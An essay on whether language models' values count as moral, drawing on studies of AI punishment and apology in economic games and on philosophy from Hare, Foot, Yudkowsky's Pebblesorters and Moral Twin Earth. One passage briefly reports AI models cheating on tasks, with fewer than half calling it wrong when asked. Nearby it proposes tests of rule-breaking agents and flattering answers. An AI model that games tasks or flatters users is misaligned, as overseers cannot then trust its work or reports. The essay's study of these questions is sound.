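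Hosseini and colleagues conclude that people reason from desert when deciding who gets a kidney, whereas models are committed to equal treatment. That describes the decisions well, but a man who drinks too much hasn't necessarily wronged anybody. Someone can consistently think that a fraudster deserves prison and that a smoker deserves the same chance of a kidney as anyone else. A case where one patient is a drunk driver and the other is the cyclist he hit would be more informative, though even then a model might reasonably treat them equally on the grounds that hospitals shouldn't punish patients.

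The models rated the patient much less responsible if he had no way of learning about the risks, while people's ratings hardly changed. In treating this ignorance as an excuse, the models followed the textbook account of blame more closely than the human participants did.

How people tell their stories also affects how much models blame them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models put more blame on narrators who condemned themselves, and attempts at self-justification tended to backfire. A confession is some evidence of guilt, so the models may have been responding sensibly. However, the paper acknowledges that its rewritten stories changed the moral evidence as well as the rhetoric.

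Models will also recommend punishment, but it is rarely clear what they think the punishment is for. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models read about cases of negligence and rate their agreement with the statement "Recommended punishment should be severe." When the experimenters steered models towards anger, models that reasoned first tended to recommend harsher punishment, as angry people do. When models answered without reasoning first, the effect sometimes disappeared or reversed. A high rating could equally reflect desert or a belief that strict courts make careless drivers take more care.

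### Paying to punish

Economic games let researchers observe punishment instead of asking about it. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents built from four models with 1,159 Chinese adults. In each trial, one player divided 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. The participant, who had 10 points and no stake in the division, could give up between zero and nine of them to wipe out the divider's earnings. Each trial involved new players, so punishing someone couldn't bring the participant better treatment later.

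All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for a person, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishing became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high, with little gradual change.

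This is the closest that research on models has come to testing punishment without deterrence, but it doesn't isolate desert. A participant who gains nothing from punishing may still hope that the divider will treat the next person better. The penalty was also all or nothing, so a player who kept one point more than his share lost all 16. Someone who cared about desert would probably want a milder penalty for him. And the researchers gave each agent the profile of a real participant, including a score for sensitivity to injustice, so the agents may have been imitating that person.

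Liu and colleagues also found that agents punished more when they first had to report their emotions as numbers. They take this as evidence that emotion-like states, and not just patterns inherited from training text, guide the models' decisions. But a question about feelings could lead a model to imitate the angry people in its training text, who often punish.

Reasoning changes how often models punish, but not in a consistent direction. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested models in a similar one-shot game. In 98 of 100 trials, GPT-4o paid to punish a player who had mistreated someone else, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more often than its other model, in 100 trials compared with 95. GPT-4o punished in only 13 trials when the player had mistreated GPT-4o itself, so its punishments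 don't look much like revenge.

GPT-4o behaved very differently in Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game in which each could contribute tokens to a common fund or keep them and still benefit from the others' contributions. In groups that allowed sanctions, a member could spend one token to punish another by taking three tokens away, or to reward another by giving it one. People in a comparable experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward. The models' ratios ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 0.88 for one version of o3-mini.

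GPT-4o may prefer rewarding to punishing when it can do either. It also had little to punish, because no copy of it ever kept three-quarters or more of its tokens. Because the same players met again, any punishment could have been an attempt to get better treatment in later rounds, so we can't use this game to tell desert from deterrence either.

Some models punish the wrong players. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a similar game on the Qwen 2.5 family of open-weight models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model punished players by 0.62 more units for each extra token they contributed. The 32-billion version tended to punish low contributors instead. Teo warns that the direction was unstable across model sizes and wordings. The 7-billion version punished low contributors in the first round but high contributors over the whole game. These punishments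 didn't come from a steady view about who deserved them.

### Removing the benefits of punishment

None of these studies lets the model choose how severe a punishment should be when punishing has no benefit. Choosing proportionate penalties wouldn't be enough to show that the model believes in desert, because a consequentialist also has reason to prefer them. As *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) notes, a light penalty may fail to deter and a heavy one may do needless harm.

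A better experiment could describe a cashier who takes £200 from a colleague's locker, either on purpose or because she mistakes the locker for her own. She has since returned the money. In one version, other staff will hear about any punishment and she may be tempted again. In the other, the researcher stipulates that she will never steal whatever happens, and that nobody else will ever learn of the theft or the punishment. The model recommends a severity *S* from 0 to 10, and the part that reflects desert is

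*D* = *S*(on purpose, no benefit) − *S*(by mistake, no benefit)

Suppose the model recommends 6 for the deliberate theft when punishment would deter, 2 for the same theft when punishment would do no good, and 0 for the mistake. Then *D* is 2, and the other four points of the 6 come from the expected benefits. Models, like people, may answer as if punishment would do some good even when told it wouldn't, so the researcher should also ask what good it would do and discard answers that mention deterrence.

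A model whose answers matched Clara's view would have a *D* of zero, so the researcher should ask whether the colleague would be right to resent the theft, and whether the cashier owes her an apology even after returning the money. A model that answered yes about the deliberate theft and no about a guest's missing tie would have the thinner notion of blameworthiness.

### What an apology shows

Language models apologise frequently, often merely because a user has complained. According to *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), the philosopher Nick Smith's conditions for a full apology include acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility, identifying the moral principles involved and having appropriate emotions such as guilt or sorrow. A model can easily write an apology that appears to meet all these conditions, so the words alone are weak evidence that it judges itself to be at fault.

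*Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots can't really apologise because they lack the moral agency this takes. On its account, apologising requires being able to change one's behaviour intentionally, and moral agency requires making plans and cultivating long-term relationships. A chatbot that forgets each conversation does fail the relationship requirement, but it is harder to deny that agents that carry out long tasks make plans. In any case, a man with no memory of yesterday could still judge that what he did a minute ago was wrong.

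A model's behaviour after apologising is more informative. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told two copies of a model how they had supposedly played the last round, let each decide whether to apologise, and then asked for their next moves.

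| Model | Apologies after its own defection, compared with after the other player's | Cooperated after apologising for its own defection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 points more | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95 points more | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 points more | 73% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 11 points fewer | 48% |

The first column comes from trials in which the models also learned about an earlier round. Both columns cover cases in which only one player had defected.

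Gemini and GPT-5.5 apologised when they were at fault and then behaved better. Claude was less selective about when it apologised, but its apologies still meant something, since it cooperated only 41% of the time after defecting without apologising. Mistral's apologies were almost meaningless. In 30 trials without earlier history, one copy had exploited the other, both apologised, and both then defected. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 94% of the time if it hadn't apologised and 49% if it had.

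Guilt would produce Gemini's pattern, but so would good strategy. The prompt described a repeated game, where an apology can help restore cooperation. The models also hadn't chosen the moves they apologised for. Ufeoshi and colleagues don't claim to have measured remorse. In a second experiment, they let an apologising model take on some of the other player's penalty. Compensation is usually better evidence of remorse than words, but we don't know whether losing points in a game matters to a model.

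Admissions of fault have a similar weakness when someone asks for them. AISI's models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and those that did were answering a question. Guilt makes people own up without being asked, repair the damage and avoid repeating what they did.

Researchers could test for guilt with an agent that discovers mid-task that a file another team needs is missing. The log, which nobody else will read, would show one of three causes: the agent deleted the file by taking a shortcut that broke a rule, it deleted the file by following a mistaken instruction, or another agent took the shortcut. They could measure whether the agent reports the loss, how much of its own work it sacrifices to restore the file, and whether it later avoids similar shortcuts. An agent that did the same amount in all three cases would care about the damage, which is admirable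 but isn't guilt. If it did more when it had broken the rule itself, it would have at least part of what guilt does.

Whether that would amount to guilt depends on whether guilt has to hurt. If a woman ruined her friend's wedding and then cheerfully put everything right, the friend might wonder whether the woman had understood what she did. If feeling bad is part of what a wrongdoer deserves, an agent without feelings couldn't give itself everything it deserved. But both the woman and the agent could still sincerely judge that they had done wrong.

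## Whether moral values must have a particular subject matter

An agent could judge that it had done wrong, try to make amends and hold everyone else to the same standard, even if that standard concerned something completely pointless. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a species like this in his 2008 story *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*. The Pebblesorters think nothing matters more than building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They eat, mate and trade only to sort more pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, though the reader may notice that the heaps they now accept all contain a prime number of pebbles.

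Three thousand years ago, the Pebblesorters' Great Leader Biko declared that a heap of 91 pebbles (7 × 13) was correct. Educated Pebblesorters came to doubt this over the following centuries, and they eventually scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's own. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, the prime factors of 1,957.

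The Pebblesorters' judgements about heaps meet most of the criteria that philosophers have proposed for moral judgements. A heap of 91 is incorrect whatever a ruler says and however much its builder likes it. The same verdict applies to every heap of that size, whoever built it, and Pebblesorters will die for it. The story doesn't mention guilt or blame, but it could easily include a Pebblesorter who feels guilty about leaving a heap of eight standing.

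Yudkowsky wrote the story to mock the idea that any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover the right values. The Pebblesorters are sure that no superintelligence could be stupid enough to build heaps of eight. The story also raises the question of whether a judgement can be moral solely because of the role it plays in someone's life, or must also be about a particular subject, such as harm or fairness.

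### The missionary and the cannibals

Hare thought a value counts as moral because of its role, not its subject matter. In *The Language of Morals*, he imagines a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that gives their word for "good". The islanders use the word to commend people who are bold and collect many scalps, while the missionary uses it to commend people who are meek and gentle and collect no scalps.

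The islanders understand the missionary and are surprised only by the people he admires. They can argue with him about whether scalp-collectors are good, because he and they use the word for the same purpose. If the word had meant "red" and he had applied it to grass, they would have concluded that he hadn't learned it properly.

In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) credit Hare with an earlier argument for their conclusion. Their best-known version of the argument, Moral Twin Earth, adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is XYZ instead of H₂O. As *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains, most people think that "water" refers to H₂O when we say it and to XYZ when our twins say it, and a good explanation is that such a word refers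 to whatever substance causes people to use it as they do. We can therefore both be right if we say that water contains hydrogen and our twins say that it doesn't.

Some philosophers, including Richard Boyd, think moral words work in a similar way. Horgan and Timmons argue against them as follows:

1. Suppose that one property governs how people on Earth use the word "right", and that a consequentialist theory describes it. Roughly, they call an act right when it has the best results.
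2. On Moral Twin Earth, a different property governs the use of "right". A theory that forbids some acts even when they would have the best results describes it.
3. The word otherwise plays the same role on both planets. People use it when they reason about wellbeing, they usually do what they call right, and they let it override most other considerations.
4. A visitor from Earth says that it is right to break a promise to one person in order to help two others slightly more. Her host says that it isn't.
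5. If "right" worked like "water", both of them would be telling the truth about different properties, and they would have nothing to argue about.
6. They do seem to have something to argue about, so "right" doesn't work like "water".

In the 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons use Martians in place of twins. They call it "chauvinistic" to build one group's moral standards into the meaning of moral words, since humans and Martians who lived and traded together would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. They add that Putnam and his colleague Robert Nozick disagreed deeply about whether governments may spend money on welfare, and that it would be absurd to say the two men were only using words differently.

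Not everyone accepts the sixth step. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses critics who say the two speakers only seem to disagree. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example is no longer convincing once someone fills in the details.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that subject matter is irrelevant, because in the third step moral judgements on both planets have the same subject. Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat* quotes a later version in which Horgan and Timmons stipulate that the twins use their moral words to reason about "the well-being of persons". Hare's islanders also use their word to judge people's characters and how they treat others. Both examples show that people can make moral judgements while disagreeing about which acts are right, but neither shows whether judgements about pebbles could be moral.

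Elliott and Isserow do change the subject matter, imagining visitors who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who say that doing what is "obligatory" burns fat and lengthens life. We would be much more tempted to say that these visitors were using our moral words to talk about exercise. But they sound as if they are giving health advice, so their words may also play a different role from ours. The Pebblesorters are a better test because only the subject matter changes.

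### Conflict without a shared subject

We could come into conflict with the Pebblesorters. Suppose a sea wall protects a village, and they want to scatter its stones because their number is incorrect. We would say that they mustn't, and they would say that they must. If a sense of real disagreement were enough to show that both sides are making moral judgements, the Pebblesorters' judgements would count as moral.

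Elliott and Isserow argue that people can really disagree even if their words have different meanings and they misunderstand each other, so disagreement isn't enough to show that they mean the same thing. In one example, a man seems to say that torturing conscious beings for fun is acceptable, but in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". He and his horrified listener are talking about different groups, but they still disagree about whether it is acceptable to torture beings that are both conscious and able to speak.

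People can also conflict over what to do without disagreeing about any fact. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* suggests that the conflict between the two planets may lie in the last "ought" before action, after each side has said what is right by its own standards. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a similar point: two communities could each have beliefs that are true in their own terms and still act against each other. The Pebblesorters may be right that the wall is incorrect while we are right that scattering it would drown people. A birdwatcher and a golfer can fight over a marsh in the same way, though neither need be making a moral judgement.

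### Foot on clasping hands

Philippa Foot thought that subject matter limits what can be a moral judgement. In *Moral Arguments*, Foot (1958) describes Hare's account of moral reasoning. Someone combines a factual premise, such as "this is stealing", with an evaluative one, such as "stealing is bad", and concludes that this act is bad. On this account, the form of the argument doesn't restrict the evaluative premise, so a man could just as well start from the premise that everyone ought to clasp their hands three times an hour.

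In "Moral Beliefs", Foot denies that just any premise can support the judgment that something is good. She begins with pride, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she thinks people can feel only about something they see as an achievement or advantage. It would make no sense to be proud of laying one hand on the other three times in an hour, unless, for example, a stroke had made this difficult. She thinks "good" is limited in a similar way. A man who considers hand-clasping a duty and praises others for it is not yet judging it good, because nothing connects it with anything that could make it good.

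Hare could reply that the man's judgement is bizarre but still moral, because he reproaches people who don't clasp their hands and never makes an exception for himself. That reply has some force, since we might well say that he thinks clasping is his duty. But we would also want to know why he thinks so. If he thought that clasping prevented earthquakes, we would take him to have an ordinary concern for other people and a false belief about earthquakes. If he said only that hands must be clasped, we would begin to suspect a compulsion.

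So the restriction applies to the purpose of a rule, not to the kind of act it covers. If the Pebblesorters believed that incorrect heaps trapped the souls of their ancestors, they would be scattering them to rescue those souls, but Yudkowsky gives them no such belief.

The philosopher G. J. Warnock went further than Foot. In *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?*, Mary Midgley quotes his list of four possible marks of a moral view: the feelings that surround it, its importance in a person's life, its universalizability and its topic, which is human happiness, interests or needs. He thought the topic was probably the most central and that the other three followed from it. On his account, people feel a special awe for a principle, for instance, because they believe it deeply affects human happiness. Midgley thinks he overemphasized content. But if he was even roughly right about people, the Pebblesorters'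 values have the other three marks without the topic that usually produces them.

### How wide the subject is

Joyce includes in his list that moral judgements chiefly govern relations between people. If they always had to, Anna's judgement that it is wrong to trap stray cats would not be moral, since the trapper may not be wronging any person. Because Joyce writes "chiefly", he can treat judgements about cruelty to animals as less central cases of moral judgement.

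Rules about food and burial are harder to fit into a definition of morality based on relations between people, because many societies take them as seriously as rules about killing. Such a definition can accommodate these rules if it only describes what morality is mostly about, but not if it sets a strict requirement for what counts as moral. The philosopher Ben Fraser defends Joyce's account of moral judgement against two of Stich's objections in *The nature of moral judgments and the extent of the moral domain*.

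A looser requirement is that whoever makes the judgement must think something matters for somebody's sake, where "somebody" may be an animal, a god or a dead ancestor. This allows the cat traps and a burial rule meant to honour the dead, but excludes pebbles and hand-clasping. The boundary is still unclear, though. People who condemn eating a dead pet often can't say whom it harms, just as the Pebblesorters can't explain their heaps. Most of us would call the condemnation moral anyway, perhaps because we assume it has something to do with respect for the pet.

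### What "right" refers to

Yudkowsky gives subject matter a much larger role. He thinks "right" refers to the things that human values pick out, such as the welfare of sentient beings. The Pebblesorters care and talk about something else, which he calls "p-right", so they aren't mistaken about what is right. Humans and Pebblesorters could agree that splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is p-right, and that this gives humans no reason to do it. He denies that this makes him a relativist. In his view, humans really are better than Pebblesorters, because humans care about sentient lives and that is part of what "better" means.

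This describes our relation to the Pebblesorters well, but it fits Horgan and Timmons's Martians less well. The Martians worry about wellbeing, keep promises and argue about justice, yet on this account, if their values differed from ours even after long reflection, their word "right" would refer to something other than rightness. Yudkowsky allows that other species may do some right things. But an account of what "right" refers to doesn't have to settle who is making moral judgments. In the descriptive sense, the Martians clearly have a morality, whether or not we endorse it.

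Sayre-McCord (1997), in *'Good' On Twin Earth*, looks for an account less tied to human beings. He compares moral words with words like "water", but thinks that moral theory, not natural science, determines which things are of the same kind. Followers of Rawls, utilitarians and egalitarians apply "just" by different tests, but all are talking about justice because they developed those tests in response to examples of the same moral kind. Even people badly misled by ideology or self-interest can be talking about justice, if justice still helps explain how they use the word.

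He then imagines a community whose word "justice" guides action as ours does, but which applies it only to whatever fits the existing social rules, none of which are even approximately just. He thinks these people are talking about social approval, not justice. We would still be at odds with them, but he describes this as a conflict of attitude, in which we think they should care about justice and they don't.

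That seems right about how to translate their word, but it doesn't follow that they make no moral judgements. A warrior society might have no word for justice and still condemn cowardice and betrayal as moral failings. Sayre-McCord's approach also makes translation depend on the best moral theory, so people who disagree about that theory may disagree about who is talking about justice. Someone who only wants to classify a set of values would do better to use Foot's test and ask what a rule is supposed to be for.

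### Asking whether it would be good

In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks proposes a requirement about the content of moral judgements that doesn't specify a topic. He thinks they are about what is right or good in a sense that can't be reduced to anything else. However someone describes an act, it must still make sense to ask whether the act would be good. Asking this gives people some distance from their motives, since they can notice that they want something and then decide whether to pursue it.

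The Pebblesorters never seem to take this step. They argue about which heaps are correct, and some doubt that there is any fact of the matter, but nobody asks whether building correct heaps is a good way to spend a life. If one of them did, and could change her behaviour because of the answer, she would look much more like someone with a morality.

Sparks applies his requirement to machines. An agent that can only maximise a fixed reward cannot step back from that goal. A system that predicts human moral verdicts cannot step back from its goal either, and it would also preserve the mistakes of the people it copied. He is not satisfied with the AI researcher Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people want by watching them, because people can want terrible things. Even a machine that was certain of what people preferred should be able to ask whether providing it would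 be right.

Sparks goes too far when he says that someone who takes "right" to mean "maximises utility" fails to make moral judgements. A utilitarian who held this theory could still be appalled by cruelty and act to stop it. She would be wrong about what her word means, as people before Lavoisier were wrong about water. What matters is whether she can use the concept to question her own aims. A researcher could test this in a language model by telling it that raters strongly prefer a certain flattering answer and asking whether giving that answer would be good. If "good" only meant "preferred by raters" to the model, it would treat the question as already settled. If it replied that the flattering answer would mislead the user, and then gave a different one, it would have some of the distance from its own aims that Sparks wants.

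### The moral concerns of language models

Language models are trained on human text, so they are unlikely to be Pebblesorters. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models 116 one-sentence stories that an earlier study had shown to a representative sample of Americans. The models rated how wrong each act was, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Most stories described a violation of one of six moral foundations, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers (fairness) or a man telling his fiancée to join his political party (liberty). The rest described acts that broke only social norms, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

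The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. On average, they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. Most models scored the breaches of social norms at about zero. Only the models from xAI and Meta rated these breaches at least as severely as people did.

If moral values must have a particular subject matter, this is some evidence that the models' values meet that requirement. Most of these models apply "wrong" to acts that hurt, cheat or coerce people, and not to things like a man's telephone. Yu and colleagues' finding that models represent violations of care differently from bad manners is further evidence, even if the difference reflects only whether someone gets hurt.

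Kirgis also found that larger and more capable models from nearly every company were further from the human averages. Their values are still moral values. Someone who cares more about fairness and less about loyalty than her neighbours do has a moral disagreement with them, as the visitor to Moral Twin Earth does with her host. Kirgis suggests that the models' low ratings for loyalty may come from training in honesty, since honesty and loyalty often conflict. In one of the loyalty stories, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, and a model trained to be candid may not rate that as very wrong.

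Sanctity is the foundation where a strict version of Joyce's requirement, that morality must concern relations between people, would make a difference. In one story, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for his dinner. Nobody else is involved, so under this requirement, a person who calls the act extremely wrong is not making a moral judgement. A model that calls the act not at all wrong may be applying something like this requirement, or its values may be more liberal than the average American's.

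Because researchers chose the survey's topics in advance, it can show how models rate cruelty and cheating, but not how much of what the models learned in training concerns such topics. It also includes no models newer than 2025.

For Hare, a model's ratings would show very little about whether its values are moral, because it could give them without commending or condemning anything. He would want to know whether it acts on them. Subject matter is probably the easiest criterion for a deployed model to meet, because a model learns the topics of human morality from its training text, whether or not it also learns the role moral judgements play in people's lives.

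### Tone, format and brand

Training also gives models values that have no obvious moral subject, such as avoiding slang, writing in paragraphs or printing the company's name correctly. Kirgis didn't ask about these, and most models probably treat them as house rules. But suppose a developer trained a model so heavily on them that it condemned every breach, by any writer, whatever the writer wanted and even if the developer had dropped the rule. Suppose too that it acted on these judgements at some cost to its other goals. The two views would then classify its values differently:

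| What the model condemns | The reason it gives | If only role matters | If subject matter is also required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joking with a widow about her husband's death | It would hurt her | Moral | Moral |
| Using a bulleted list | Lists are wrong | Moral | Not moral |
| Using a bulleted list for a blind reader | Her software reads lists badly | Moral | Moral |
| Printing the company's name in lower case | The name has a capital | Moral | Not moral |
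| Recommending the company's heater over a safer one | A buyer could get burnt | Moral | Moral |

A developer who wants to predict what the model will do should pay attention to the role a value plays, because a model that lets layout override everything else might refuse to list the steps for treating a burn. But a user who hears that the model has moral values will expect it to care about somebody. The strong aversion to lists in the second row gives no reason to expect that, and is more like a taboo. Foot's view therefore fits what people usually want to know when they ask whether a model's values are moral.

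A fluent model will usually give a reason for objecting to lists. The reason may be that lists disrespect the reader by breaking up the argument, which would connect the rule with a person. The researcher could test this reason by telling the model that the reader has asked for a list, finds paragraphs exhausting and is the only person who will see the answer. If the model still objects, respect for the reader was not its real reason.

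Values about a brand are the hardest to classify because some of them could be a form of loyalty. If a model refuses to mock its developer in front of a competitor, the refusal might serve to protect a trademark, or it might reflect the view, common among employees, that disparaging the people one works with is a kind of betrayal. To tell these apart, a researcher could tell the model that all the staff had left and that an investor had bought the company's name to sell kettles. Loyalty to the former staff should not oblige the model to protect the new business.

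## Whether values produced by training can be the system's own

Suppose a model refuses to mock its former developers even though their company has closed and nobody would mind. The model looks loyal, but a sceptic might say the loyalty is the developers' value rather than the model's, because they trained it to behave this way to suit themselves. Another sceptic might say there is no loyalty at all, because the model has only learned to write what loyal people write.

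The installation objection is that a model has values, but they are somebody else's. The copying objection is that nothing in the model judges or values anything, so it needs a separate answer.

### Lu's three conditions

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, develops the installation objection by distinguishing the ethics that engineers build into a system from an ethics of the system's own. A system has its own ethics, on this account, only if it has three capacities that work together:

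- **Moral reasoning:** it can work out which moral principles it should follow, as well as apply principles that somebody has given it.
- **Moral intentionality:** it intends to do what is right because of principles it has reached by its own reasoning.
- **Moral reflection:** it can examine its own moral framework and revise it on finding an inconsistency.

Lu defines all three by what they do rather than how they feel. An intention, for example, is a commitment to a plan, and someone can intend to keep a promise without feeling any desire to. A system without feelings could therefore have an ethics of its own, though Lu leaves open whether it could be morally responsible.

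Lu supports the account with a comparison from board games. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, people credited fast search and the engineers who had programmed how it evaluated positions. After AlphaGo beat the best Go players, professionals began to study its moves, and many people said it understood the game. Lu thinks we should likewise credit a system with its own ethics once outside rules no longer best explain its moral behaviour. A clever enough mimic could still fool us, but Lu replies that scientists routinely accept the best explanation without ruling out every conceivable fake.

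The comparison with AlphaGo has two weaknesses. AlphaGo could discover better moves because the rules of Go determine who wins. Ethics has no agreed test of success, so a system that arrived at a surprising new principle might have made a moral discovery or might, like the Pebblesorters, have come to value something unrelated to morality. Novelty is also an odd requirement, since most people live by a morality they learned at home and never improved on.

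Lu says that a military drone that learns in training to spare medics has not reflected morally, because the training only reinforces a way of earning points. Lu may be right about the drone, but AlphaGo also learned through rewards, in its case for winning, a goal its designers chose. If AlphaGo's understanding of Go is its own, the use of rewards can't be what rules out moral reflection in the drone.

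### Do current models meet the conditions?

Lu concludes that current systems have no ethics of their own. Lu argues that language models fail the first condition because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next token and cannot derive principles for themselves. But Lu's conditions are supposed to concern function, and prediction is a mechanism, so the argument has the same problem as dismissing human reasoning because it consists of neurons firing.

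Models can at least find moral considerations that nobody has pointed out to them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had 11 models write marking schemes for moral dilemmas, listing what a good analysis should include, and compared them with schemes by philosophers. In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, the models included 5,748 points that the philosophers had left out and missed 2,542 that the philosophers had included, counting each model separately. About 45% of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, which not everyone would count as moral considerations.

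Listing considerations falls short of deriving a principle to live by. A researcher could ask a model to judge a dozen unfamiliar cases, have it state a principle that explains its judgments, and then give it a task that is harder to complete if it follows that principle. This would also test moral intentionality. Lu is right that a refusal to help with something harmful doesn't show a moral intention if a rule required the refusal, but it doesn't rule one out either. The informative cases are ones where no rule applies and, given Knoks and Slavkovik's worry about incidental morality, behaving well earns no reward.

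Moral reflection is harder to assess. During a conversation, a model can identify a conflict between two of its verdicts and change one of them. The change is usually lost when the conversation ends, because the network itself has not changed. Similarly, a woman might realise every evening that her views on inheritance are inconsistent, and wake every morning with the old views. She can reflect, but her reflection has no lasting effect on what she believes.

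A model may also change its verdict because a user has complained, not because it has seen an inconsistency. To tell which is happening, the researcher could accuse it of inconsistency in two kinds of case. In the first, it has excused a nurse for a lie and condemned a doctor for an identical lie. In the second, it has given the same verdicts, but the nurse lied to protect a patient from a violent husband and the doctor lied to hide a mistake. A model that reflects should revise a verdict in the first case and defend both in the second.

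Someone deciding whether to rely on a model may not need to settle whether its values are its own. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that older criteria for artificial moral agents suited machines whose workings people could inspect, and offers ten functional criteria for language models, including moral concordance and context sensitivity. A model could meet both of these criteria even if its values were entirely its developer's.

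### The reply from upbringing

Like AI systems, people don't choose where their values come from. As Lu explains, evolutionary theories trace human morality to the advantages of helping relatives and people who return favours, while other theories emphasise what children learn from their culture. Many theorists combine the two. Anna may object to cat traps because her ancestors evolved a capacity for sympathy and because her mother taught her to be kind to the neighbour's cat, but we would still consider the objection her own.

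The fact that training caused a model's values can't by itself show that they aren't the model's own. People's values have causes too, so by that standard nobody would have any values of their own.

Lu accepts that human ethics has such causes but doubts that socialisation could be the origin of an AI's ethics. This doubt seems wrong for a language model, because its training text contains a vast record of people praising, blaming and forgiving each other. Training differs from a human upbringing, but the model still learns much of what it knows about right and wrong from the same people we do.

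If origin doesn't make a value someone's own, perhaps endorsement does. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to separate deep values from shallow preferences. A smoker who wishes he had no craving for cigarettes disowns the craving, while Anna endorses her concern for cats because she is glad to have it.

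A developer can train a model to endorse its values, though, just as a strict sect can teach its children to be proud of their obedience. Endorsement is better evidence that the values are the model's own when the model could have rejected them. Anna's mother might teach her to care about animals, and Anna might conclude from that concern that her mother is wrong to eat meat. Similarly, a model that learned honesty from its developer might object to the developer's misleading advertisement, even though nobody trained it to criticise advertising.

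Still, no parent has the control over a child's brain that a developer has over a network, which is perhaps why "installed" seems apt for models and insulting for children. But that control also gives the model a more settled point of view. Before the developer's later training, the model can write in almost any voice with equal conviction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites the description of language models as "a superposition of perspectives". Unless training makes one of those perspectives reasonably stable, it is hard to say which values would count as the model's own.

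Training makes a model's values only partly consistent, since the model can rank them differently in a conversation than in a school essay. This inconsistency seems a better reason to doubt that the values are the model's own than their origin in training.

### Autonomy and moral reasons

Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), gives a more demanding version of the installation objection. Gudmunsen argues that moral agents need not be conscious, but they must respond to moral reasons and be autonomous, so that they are responsible for what they do. A machine could in principle respond to moral reasons, but the usual ways of building one make it rely on people's moral judgement, so it isn't responsible for the result. A machine that didn't rely on anyone's judgement might be more autonomous, but we would have little reason to expect it to respond to moral reasons.

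Gudmunsen thinks designed systems generally lack autonomy, though some kinds of design might avoid the problem. The most promising route is to let artificial organisms evolve into moral agents. Language models are hard to class as either designed or evolved, because their developers choose the data and the rewards but nobody designs the billions of connections that result.

Part of the dispute is over whether a person's history affects her responsibility. Suppose Dora and Edith are equally honest and would give the same reasons for it. Dora grew up in the ordinary way, but psychologists secretly arranged every event of Edith's childhood to make her honest. If history matters, Edith may be less responsible for her honesty than Dora. But when Edith refuses to lie to a customer, she surely judges that lying to him would be wrong. A six-year-old who tells her brother that hitting is wrong also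 makes a moral judgement, even though her parents still answer for much of what she does. So Gudmunsen's argument, if it succeeds, counts against calling a model a responsible moral agent, but much less against calling its judgements moral.

Deference is more of a threat to the judgements themselves. Suppose a man thinks that eating animals is wrong only because a friend he trusts says so. He has a moral opinion of a sort, but he has to ask the friend whether it covers oysters. A model that had only memorised its developer's verdicts would be equally unable to judge a new case. If it can give a reason why an oyster might differ from a pig, and gives the same answer whether or not its developer would like it, it is doing more than deferring. However, it might only have become very good at predicting what its developer would say, which is the worry behind the copying objection.

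### Moral performance and moral competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a paper in *Nature* on how to test whether an AI system's moral answers are more than good guesses. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, explains the paper's central distinction with help from co-author Joshua May. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence also requires producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

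The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language (competence) from her use of it (performance). Freire and colleagues point out that people often explain human performance by competence, but that this inference is problematic for a language model. If a colleague gives you wise advice about your divorce, you will probably conclude that she understands something about marriage. A model could give the same advice because its training text contained something very similar.

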